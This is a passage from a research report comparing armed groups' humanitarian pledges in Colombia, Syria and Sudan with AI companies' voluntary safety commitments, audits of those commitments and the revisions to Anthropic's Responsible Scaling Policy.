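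Álvarez-Vanegas's 2026 study of FARC, part of the same programme, shows how an enemy offensive can weaken internal control. It uses life histories of former FARC fighters and interviews with retired members of Colombia's armed forces. Before peace talks collapsed in 2002, units often stayed in a camp for 15 days and sometimes for a month or two. One former fighter recalled that afterwards they never stayed more than two days. Constant movement brought some fighters closer together but disrupted the education of recruits, which had included respect for the local population. The army also killed experienced commanders in air strikes, and suspicion of informers led to executions, some of which were really motivated by personal feuds.

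A group under this kind of pressure may break a promise its leaders still want to keep, because fewer recruits learn the rules. The signing game leaves out this possibility because it considers only the leaders' calculation.

### Local and religious norms against landmines

Some objections to landmines are older than the international ban. Garbino and Bolton's *Protecting the innocent, the land, and the body* groups them under the three headings in its title. A mine can kill a child as easily as a soldier, which some warrior traditions consider cowardly. It can make land dangerous for years, and some Cambodians believe that spirits haunt minefields. It can also destroy a limb or body that a family's religion requires them to bury.

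Such beliefs helped create the treaty. More than 300,000 Cambodians signed a petition for a ban in the early 1990s, and campaigners worked closely with Buddhist monks who led peace marches. Cambodian campaigners and mine survivors from around the world later succeeded in adding help for victims, which early drafts had left out.

There is much less evidence that these beliefs stop armed groups from laying mines. In 1998 the Taliban called landmines "un-Islamic" and threatened to punish anyone who used them, but after losing power they relied heavily on homemade bombs, many of them triggered by a victim's weight. Garbino and Bolton acknowledge that research on the subject is very limited.

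Garbino's doctoral project, described in the Swedish Defence University's *Understanding restraint in civil wars*, tests some of the alternatives. About three in four armed groups active in 2005 used landmines or similar devices, and Garbino studies why the rest did not. One article compares the MILF, the communist New People's Army and the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines, and finds that each group's form of restraint depended on the audience it relied on most. Another, titled "It wasn't because of human rights" after a remark by one interviewee, uses archives and interviews with former members of a Colombian paramilitary organisation that made limited use of mines. The former members cited the mines' high cost and low military value.

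### What interviews can and cannot establish

That answer is more believable than most because it doesn't improve the speaker's reputation. Former fighters usually have reasons to present themselves well, particularly if they hope for an amnesty, a political career or acceptance by their neighbours. Years later, they may also remember the rules better than the times they ignored them. Serving fighters may worry that a commander will hear what they said.

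Researchers also cannot interview every group. Groups that welcome foreign visitors tend to care about their reputation abroad, so interviews have the same selection effect as studies of signatories. A 2022 study by the Geneva Academy and Geneva Call examined how armed groups interpret humanitarian rules. Heffes reports that most accepted at least some of the rules, and that several changed their views considerably during their wars. These findings can help a negotiator decide where to begin. But a group that accepts a rule in conversation may not follow it, and groups that refuse all contact probably accept fewer rules.

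Interviews are better at showing how restraint works than how common it is, but some of what they suggest agrees with the statistics. The Philippine comparison supports Jo's theory that a group's audience shapes its conduct. The FARC interviews offer one reason why Gleditsch and colleagues found more mine use during active fighting, although military need could explain that result without any loss of discipline. The RUF, which lived partly off diamonds and abducted most of its fighters, fits Whitaker's finding that groups with income from natural resources recruit more children by force.

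Statistical studies and field research measure different aspects of an armed group's organisation. Jo and colleagues found that groups with a clear structure were more likely to make commitments, but the RUF and the Congolese groups show that a hierarchy can transmit orders to loot as efficiently as orders to show restraint. None of the statistical studies measured what fighters learned in training or which offences their commanders punished. Hoover Green's research and Bangerter's comparison both suggest that these two factors predict conduct better than the existence of a hierarchy.

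The Taliban were the only jihadist group with a commitment to humanitarian law in Jo and Niehaus's data, but the guidelines of 2017–18 show that at least two others wrote rules for their fighters. A count of commitments to international law can miss such codes, so a group with no recorded commitment may still punish its fighters for some acts that the law forbids.

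## Case histories of pledges on children, civilians and truces

A case history can show details that a statistical model leaves out, such as which of a group's units kept breaking a promise and how its leaders responded. Kurdish-led forces in Syria continued to recruit some children after promising to stop. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in Sudan massacred civilians after promising to protect them. FARC in Colombia refused to renounce landmines but later helped to clear them.

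### Syria: the deed of 2014

The People's Protection Units (YPG) and their all-female counterpart, the YPJ, fought Islamic State in northern Syria. On 5 July 2014 they signed Geneva Call's deed on children and, according to Geneva Call's *Syria*, released 149 children from their ranks. NDTV's *Syrian Kurds demobilise 149 child soldiers* reported that up to 100 under-age fighters remained in an area cut off by the fighting with Islamic State.

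Human Rights Watch listed 59 children, ten of them under 15, who had joined the YPG or YPJ since the signing. The Syrian National Coalition, an opposition body, relayed the findings and a Human Rights Watch adviser's comment that fighting Islamic State did not excuse the abuses.

Part of the trouble was the age limit, which the deed sets at 18. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre describes a series of weaker promises by the Kurdish-led forces, which at first allowed children of 16 and over in non-combat roles, raised the age to 17 in 2017, and pledged to end all recruitment under 18 only in 2018. The United Nations counts a 17-year-old cook as a recruited child, so the forces' own rules may have allowed some of the cases it verified, though not those of the ten children under 15.

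Geneva Call inspected in 2017 and confirmed some violations. It gave the leadership a confidential report in the spring of 2018. That June it published *Syria* (2018), which mentioned the confirmed cases and welcomed new measures against them. Geneva Call did not publish a count.

### Syria: the action plan of 2019

By 2019 the YPG and YPJ formed the core of the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), an alliance backed by the United States. The UN had listed the YPG as a recruiter of children since 2014, and on 29 June 2019 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, signed an action plan in Geneva. UN News' *New UN-Syrian Action Plan signals an 'important day' for child protection* reports that the plan obliged the SDF to stop recruiting children and to identify and separate those already in its ranks. The plan also required the SDF to punish officers who broke the rules, according to Inter Press Service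 (2019).

The SDF issued a military order against child recruitment and opened offices where families could complain (Kurdistan 24, *SDF issues new military order to prevent child recruitment*). These measures did not last, and in November 2023 the UN and the SDF agreed on an eight-point road map that included reissuing the order and "reactivating the complaints mechanism" (United Nations, *Children and armed conflict in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

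Unlike Geneva Call, the UN publishes figures:

| Period | Children recruited, UN-verified | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 224 | YPG |
| 2018 | 313 | YPG and YPJ |
| 2019 | 283 | YPG |
| July 2020 – September 2022 | 874 | SDF |
| 2022 | 637 | SDF and associated groups |
| October 2022 – December 2024 | 463 | SDF |
| 2024 | 286 | SDF and affiliates |
| 2025 | 135 | SDF |

The figures for the two 27-month periods come from the UN's 2025 report on Syria, and the 2025 figure comes from the UN's *Children and armed conflict* (2026). News outlets and the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre relayed the others. The 2022 figure is in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Recruitment of Children by Armed Groups in Syria Rises*. The 2024 figure is the least reliable because it comes from *PKK/YPG forcefully recruited 286 children in Syria last year* (2025) in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper hostile to the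 YPG.

The UN report's comparison of the two long periods misstates SDF recruitment in the later one as 534. Elsewhere, the report gives 534 as the total for all SDF violations, including killings, and 463 as the figure for recruitment. Recruitment therefore fell by 47% from 874. If the 874 also covers every kind of violation, total violations fell by about 39%.

### Why the SDF kept recruiting children

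Weak control is the least convincing explanation. The YPG and YPJ accounted for 428 of the 463 children recruited between October 2022 and December 2024, and for 126 of the 135 in 2025. If poor discipline in the alliance were the cause, the loosely attached factions would probably have done most of the recruiting. Control may have mattered more with the Patriotic Revolutionary Youth Movement, which the UN counts separately. It recruited 52 children in the earlier period and carried out 12 of the 18 abductions that the UN verified in Syria.

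Better monitoring could explain some of the rise up to 2022, since inspectors with more access find more cases, but it cannot explain the later fall. The United Nations attributes part of the nationwide decline to underreporting, because monitors could not reach some areas affected by the fighting.

The need for fighters fits the later figures best. Between October 2022 and December 2024, Turkey, Islamic State and several Syrian forces were attacking the SDF. More than 95% of the children recruited by all parties in Syria during that period fought, ran checkpoints or guarded military sites. The Assad government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the SDF's total was less than half the figure reported for 2024, and 224 of the 254 children recruited across Syria served in support roles.

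The 2022 peak is harder to explain this way, because fighting was winding down in most of the country. Poverty may have contributed. The UN lists money and access to goods and services among the common reasons Syrian children joined armed groups, so recruiters could find willing teenagers even when the groups were not short of soldiers.

The action plan probably accounts for some, but not all, of the fall from 874. Recruitment by all the other parties in Syria fell by roughly 29% between the same two periods, and most of them had no action plan for most of that time. If the figure of 286 for 2024 is right, most of the fall also came before the road map, because the SDF took in about 12 children a month in the 15 months before it and about 24 a month in the year after.

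The strongest evidence for the plan is that the SDF turned children away. It told the UN that, by its own count, age checks at recruitment centres had stopped more than 850 children from joining between late 2022 and the end of 2024, nearly twice as many as the UN verified as recruited. The UN credits it with screening out 50 in 2025. SDF leaders most likely accepted the rule and set up some of the procedures needed to enforce it, but tolerated exceptions in their core units when they wanted recruits.

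The SDF's pledge may end because the SDF itself disappears. In January 2026 the SDF reached an agreement with Syria's new government. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that the SDF continued to recruit children up to December 2025, but expects this to have stopped where the government took over.

### Sudan: promises by the Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began as a paramilitary force of the Sudanese state and have fought the army since April 2023. On 11 May 2023 both sides signed a declaration in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, promising to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep military forces out of hospitals, let aid through and allow civilians to leave areas of fighting safely. Humanitarian law already required most of this, and the declaration did not provide for inspectors to check compliance. Nine days later the two sides agreed to a short ceasefire, which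 both broke.

The RSF's conduct at El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, can be compared with that text almost line by line. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 victims and witnesses from the city and its surroundings. For about 18 months the RSF cut off food, water and medicine, and surrounded the city with earth walls and trenches that kept people from leaving. It captured El Fasher on 26 and 27 October 2025. Its fighters shot people in their homes and on the roads out, separated the men from fleeing families and executed them, and raped women and girls. An estimated 460 or more patients and others died at the Saudi Hospital, the last hospital still working.

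The UN mission concluded that the only reasonable inference from this conduct was an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities. In July 2026 it found an intentional policy amounting to genocide, according to FBC News' *UN probe says mass killings, rapes, abductions, starvation by Sudan force* (2026).

On 29 October, after the worst of the killing, the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, admitted "some violations". He ordered his fighters not to harm civilians or kill prisoners, and promised investigations. The RSF arrested one commander, known as Abu Lulu, who had appeared in widely shared videos executing people. The mission received no information about any trial, and nobody had disproved reports that he had been released. The RSF said publicly that it would cooperate with the mission, but then did not answer its letter or list of questions.

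On 6 November 2025 the RSF accepted a humanitarian truce proposed by the United States and three Arab governments, and on 24 November Dagalo declared a three-month truce of his own. A week later the RSF announced that it had captured Babanusa, an army garrison town in the Kordofan region.

allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the political alliance aligned with the RSF called for an immediate ceasefire, while the UN Human Rights Council unanimously condemned RSF violence around El Obeid, Kordofan's largest city. Later that month the RSF lost control of a key highway. The next day Dagalo told his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", according to AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026).

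### Why the promises did not restrain the RSF

Survivors of the assault on El Fasher identified commanders who gave orders to kill, and the mission concluded that the RSF had planned the operation and carried it out through an established hierarchy. Poor discipline therefore does not explain the killings. The RSF was organised well enough to besiege the city for 18 months, and it could have ordered its fighters to spare residents before the assault as easily as it did afterwards.

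The promises look like an attempt to gain standing abroad with almost no risk. In the signing game's terms, the RSF had very little to lose from being caught. It admitted no inspectors who could embarrass it, and it appears to have received military supplies from abroad despite a UN arms embargo. The RSF did seek approval, but apparently not from anyone who would withhold something it needed. Jo's theory predicts little restraint from a group whose sponsors do not demand it.

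Reputation may not have been the RSF's only motive, since a truce also gives an army time to rest and resupply. Sudan's government has objected to a humanitarian armistice, arguing that it would let the RSF rearm and redeploy, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Warns Against Exploiting Humanitarian Armistice to Impose Political Conditions* (2026). The government is the RSF's enemy and has its own reasons to reject a truce, but the objection is plausible. The case therefore shows how little easily made promises are worth, but it doesn't prove that the RSF made them for reputation alone.

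The RSF has also told the UN that it is interested in an action plan on children, and has named officials to work on one. The United Nations verified these violations in Sudan in 2025:

| Violation | RSF | Army | All parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children killed or maimed | 740 | 277 | 1,331 |
| Children subjected to sexual violence | 161 | 16 | 193 |
| Children abducted | 126 | 4 | 137 |
| Attacks on schools and hospitals | 73 | 21 | 115 |
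| Children recruited | 28 | 31 | 63 |

Most action plans cover recruitment, the only row in which the RSF's figure is lower than the army's. The 28 cases are probably a severe undercount. Several witnesses told the fact-finding mission that the RSF used a substantial number of children in El Fasher, and the closure of the UN's mission in Sudan has left the UN less able to verify such reports. A plan limited to recruitment would not cover most of the RSF's violations against children.

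### Colombia: mine clearance without a deed

FARC used landmines to slow a stronger army, and for years refused to sign Geneva Call's deed. In March 2015, during peace talks in Havana, it and the government agreed to clear some mined areas together. FARC members pointed out where the mines were, soldiers removed them, and Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation, supervised the work. Clearance started at El Orejón, a hamlet in the north-west.

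In May 2015 the army killed 26 FARC fighters in an attack, and FARC then called off the ceasefire it had declared the previous December. The clearance project continued anyway. The government and FARC signed a final peace agreement in 2016, and FARC handed over its weapons in 2017.

FARC did make a promise in 2015, but it made it to the government as part of a bargain, whereas a deed would have disarmed only FARC. The approach of peace explains the promise better than concern for reputation does, because FARC had reason to care about its image throughout the years in which it refused the deed. By 2015 its leaders were negotiating their entry into civilian politics, and mines were losing their military value to them. The government also gained from the deal, because FARC knew best where the mines were.

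The restraint did not extend to FARC dissident groups, which stayed out of the peace agreement or later took up arms again. In 2025 they recruited 262 of the 371 children whose recruitment the UN verified in Colombia. Mines and other explosive ordnance caused 24 of the country's 92 verified child casualties that year.

### What a comparison of three cases can support

A chain of command and a public promise do not guarantee restraint, since the RSF had both and still did not show it. A group can give up mines without signing a deed, as FARC did. A signatory can also do more to carry out its pledge than it did at the start while still breaking it, as the SDF seems to have done.

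These three cases cannot show how often any of this happens. All three are large, well-known forces with unusually full records, and they were selected for their contrast. Including the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, which gave up mines before it signed, would have made pledges look better, or at least harmless. The outcomes also differ in kind, so 135 recruited children cannot be weighed against a cleared minefield. And no one can observe what the SDF would have done without signing an action plan, so the estimate of what the plan achieved depends on a rough comparison with other Syrian forces.

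The SDF and FARC let outsiders see what they were doing, while the RSF ignored the investigators' questions. Openness may have encouraged restraint, or groups already inclined to restraint may have been more willing to be observed, and three cases are too few to tell which.

### Government forces in the same UN count

In 2025 the UN verified 38,558 grave violations against 24,174 children, the highest number since it began this work. Government forces committed the majority. According to UN News' *‘Darkest chapter’* (2026), this was the first time they had committed more violations than armed groups.

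Government forces were the main perpetrators of killing and maiming, attacks on schools and hospitals, and the obstruction of aid. The UN does not name them as the main perpetrators of recruitment, abduction or sexual violence. This difference is partly because air strikes and artillery kill many children at once, and most armed groups have no air force. Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory accounted for 12,445 of the violations, nearly a third of the world total, so much of the change also comes from one conflict.

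These figures do not show that armed groups have become more restrained. Their share of violations falls whenever governments do worse, and in Sudan the RSF killed or maimed far more children than the army did. But the figures do undermine the idea that joining treaties secures good conduct, since all states have accepted the Geneva Conventions.

Governments' action plans have a mixed record too. Five of the nine state forces on the UN's main list have concluded a plan or something similar, compared with 15 of the 59 armed groups. Myanmar's army signed one on child recruitment in 2012. The UN is still urging the army to ensure that no child is recruited, and attributes 962 of the country's 1,227 child casualties in 2025 to the army and its allies. The 2012 plan does not cover killing and maiming, and the UN is asking for another plan that does.

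Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* warns that humanitarian law loses credibility when states are seen to disregard it, and that some armed groups engaged with the rules while states eroded them. Geneva Call depends on armed groups' willingness to talk, so it has reason to notice the cooperative ones. The warning still matters for groups that restrain themselves in the hope that their enemies will do the same, because many governments gave them little reason to continue in 2025.

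## Audits of developers' published commitments

Unlike signatories of the landmine deed, the companies that made commitments at the White House did not agree to inspections, and the White House did not arrange for anyone to check on them. Outside auditors have had to work mainly from what the companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each scored zero or one, and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

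One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The commitment does not define "empower", so Wang and colleagues gave the point only to companies that identified such a team and documented that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. They searched each company's blog posts, policies and technical reports, partly with an AI search tool, and two of them scored each company independently. Google and Inflection got the point because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies did not get the point. They included OpenAI, which also missed four other indicators but still had the highest total score, 25 out of 30 (83.3%).

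The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people scoring one or zero at random would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "protecting children".

Different versions of the study report an average score of 52%, 53% or 54%. The published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%. By any of these figures, the average signatory had public evidence for about half of the indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%.

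Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The average here was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but this cannot be right. With 11 companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.)

The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average score of 92.2%. Half of them had no models that produce audio or images but still got full marks. This commitment has four indicators, so full marks add 13 percentage points to a company's total. By contrast, companies that mostly do not develop models could get zero on the model weights commitment for not describing how they guard weights.

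### Why silence counts against a company

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The researchers count a lack of disclosure as failure anyway, because the companies made their promises in public and can raise their own scores by publishing more. Every indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

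The White House study gives a zero for any indicator on which a company has published nothing. If it left those indicators out, a company could improve its average by hiding its weak points. Jo and Thomson similarly counted unclear reports on access to detainees as refusals. A zero in the White House study can also mean that a company's documents fell short, so readers cannot tell from the totals how much of the low average is due to secrecy.

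Companies do not always answer fully when asked directly about their commitments. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done to meet each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) replied with a general statement that covered the encryption of customers' data but not the protection of its own models' weights.

Relying on companies' own documents can also inflate their scores. OpenAI got the points for testing its models internally and externally. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, in one week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks to treat all companies alike, so such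 evidence could not lower a score.

### Who published a safety framework

The promise that companies made around the Seoul summit is easier to check because it required them to publish a safety framework before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that 10 of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−.

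Four more companies joined after the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows what the 20 signatories went on to publish:

| Published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
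| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

More than half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so they were published either in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it. xAI did not release its final version until August.

Three of the signatories that published nothing, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the problem is not specific to China and counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. The eight evidently include IBM and Samsung. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the French company Mistral still had no framework in June 2026. Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have none either, but they never signed the commitment.

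### What the frameworks promise

The frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their core promises "if-then commitments" because they require a response only if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the non-profit research group SaferAI, assessed how firm these promises are. It scored the 12 texts against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 texts' provisions on each point would score 54%, which means competitors' documents already contain much of what is missing.

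These percentages are not comparable with those in the White House study, where OpenAI's 83% is the share of indicators for which it had published evidence. Its 33% here measures how close its framework comes to a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the texts use words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure severity. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes a breach almost impossible to establish. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which is an escape clause and could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

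All 12 also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Signatories of the landmine deed, by contrast, acknowledge that Geneva Call may publicise their non-compliance.

### Publishing, following and reducing risk

A company can publish a safety framework without following it, and can follow one that does little to reduce risk. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it broke that promise in July 2025 by releasing the model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The draft framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

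xAI's framework still scored 16%, the same as Nvidia's, because Stelling and colleagues assess the text at face value. They point out that the opposite error is possible too, since a company with careful internal practices and a thin document would score too low.

It is harder to establish whether a framework reduces risk. A company could follow its policy exactly but have set its capability threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it. Stelling and colleagues had no access to the internal documents or test data that could reveal this. They suggest that bringing typical frameworks up to the best current practice could improve safety substantially, but this assumes that better frameworks lower risk.

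### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and it hopes the index will put reputational pressure on companies. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

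The index's average score cannot show whether a company kept its commitments. It combines measures of whether companies publish commitments, follow them and reduce risk, and it includes some things that no company promised. The risk assessment section covers tests that companies have carried out. The current harms section includes models' performance on safety benchmarks, which is closer to a measure of risk. In the information sharing section, companies get credit for publishing documents, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

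The grades also barely reflect the largest change in the commitments. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news of the index. But Anthropic's overall score only moved from 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.66 six months later, on a scale where an A is 4. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, although it had removed the commitment to pause from its policy in between. The new framework was comparatively detailed and included outside audits, and the reviewers may have given these more weight than the lost pledge.

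xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 over the same six months. It also left the survey unanswered for the first time, and the institute added two indicators and a reviewer. The drop may therefore reflect worse conduct, less disclosure or a different test.

The Chinese companies' grades are especially hard to interpret. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all lack safety frameworks, but in that category Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D− and Mistral got an F. The institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own choices.

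### What predicts a high score

The table compares results from the three audits. A dash means that the audit did not cover the company.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | 2026 index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
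| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Inflection | 37% | no framework | – |
| Apple | 13% | – | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | – | no framework | D− |
| Alibaba | – | no framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | – | no framework | F |
| Mistral | – | no framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three columns, but this result is less impressive because all three audits depend heavily on what companies publish.

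Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% on them, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. These are nearly the same comparison, because all six forum members signed in July. The seventh July signer, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, level with the lowest scores in the September group. This suggests that signing early does not by itself lead to a high score, but Inflection is the only company that can separate the effect of early signing from that of forum membership.

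Forum membership also earned points directly. Seven companies received credit on the indicator for sharing information about risks, mostly because they were members. This credit accounts for about 3 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and other companies.

Company size is a poor predictor of score. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Google and Microsoft, which are much bigger. A more plausible explanation for the differences is that the White House wrote the commitments with developers of the most capable models in mind, so a data company such as Palantir had less to report.

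None of the audits measured public exposure. G42, an Emirati company much less well known than Google or Meta, had the third-best framework in Stelling and colleagues' review, which suggests that a company does not need to be famous to score well. But the review discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42 may have known what the reviewers were looking for.

Rankings based on disclosure can also change quickly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored six companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. A trait that predicted high scores in one year might therefore not predict them two years later.

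Even a stable predictor would not show that the commitments changed developers' practices. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. Unlike Gleditsch and colleagues' data on landmines, the White House study covers only signers, and it has no scores from before July 2023.

The 2026 index includes companies that signed the Seoul promise and companies that did not, but too few to compare the two groups reliably. Among the four companies without a framework, the signatories Z.ai and Mistral scored 0.88 and 0.33, and the non-signatories Alibaba and DeepSeek scored 0.87 and 0.47.

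## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework an AI company published. Anthropic keeps the policy's old versions online with notes on each change, which makes this the best-documented case of a developer revising a demanding commitment.

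### The promise of 2023

Anthropic wrote the policy in September 2023 to deal with dangers that its models did not yet pose. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. The safeguards came in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, includes tighter security and programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

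Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

When it announced the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and competitors to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks within months.

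### Two escape clauses

The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but not in response to ordinary competition. Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help with the defence.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

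The commitment to pause therefore depended on competitors' conduct for the 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. But Anthropic could have used the clause only if it concluded that a rival was crossing a threshold with weaker safeguards.

### Nine versions

The table is based on the change notes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Williams and Freund's account of the escape clauses.

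| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets thresholds, safeguard levels and the pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broadens the escape clause; requires full tests every six months instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
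| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause; adds Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets a trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
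| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; lets fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Anthropic committed some small breaches in the first year. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. It addressed the lateness partly by changing the rule, because it had found that a three-month interval led to rushed tests.

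The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could not tell from its tests whether its models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers.

In the same month, version 2.2 dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threat came mainly from many users bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but Anthropic loosened the standard just as it was putting ASL-3 into effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met the original.

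### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

In version 3.0 Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause, along with the tiers above ASL-3. It also raised the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and crossing it did not require an affirmative case.

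Many of the stricter safeguards became recommendations to the whole industry. One is security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, a standard the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold:

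- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

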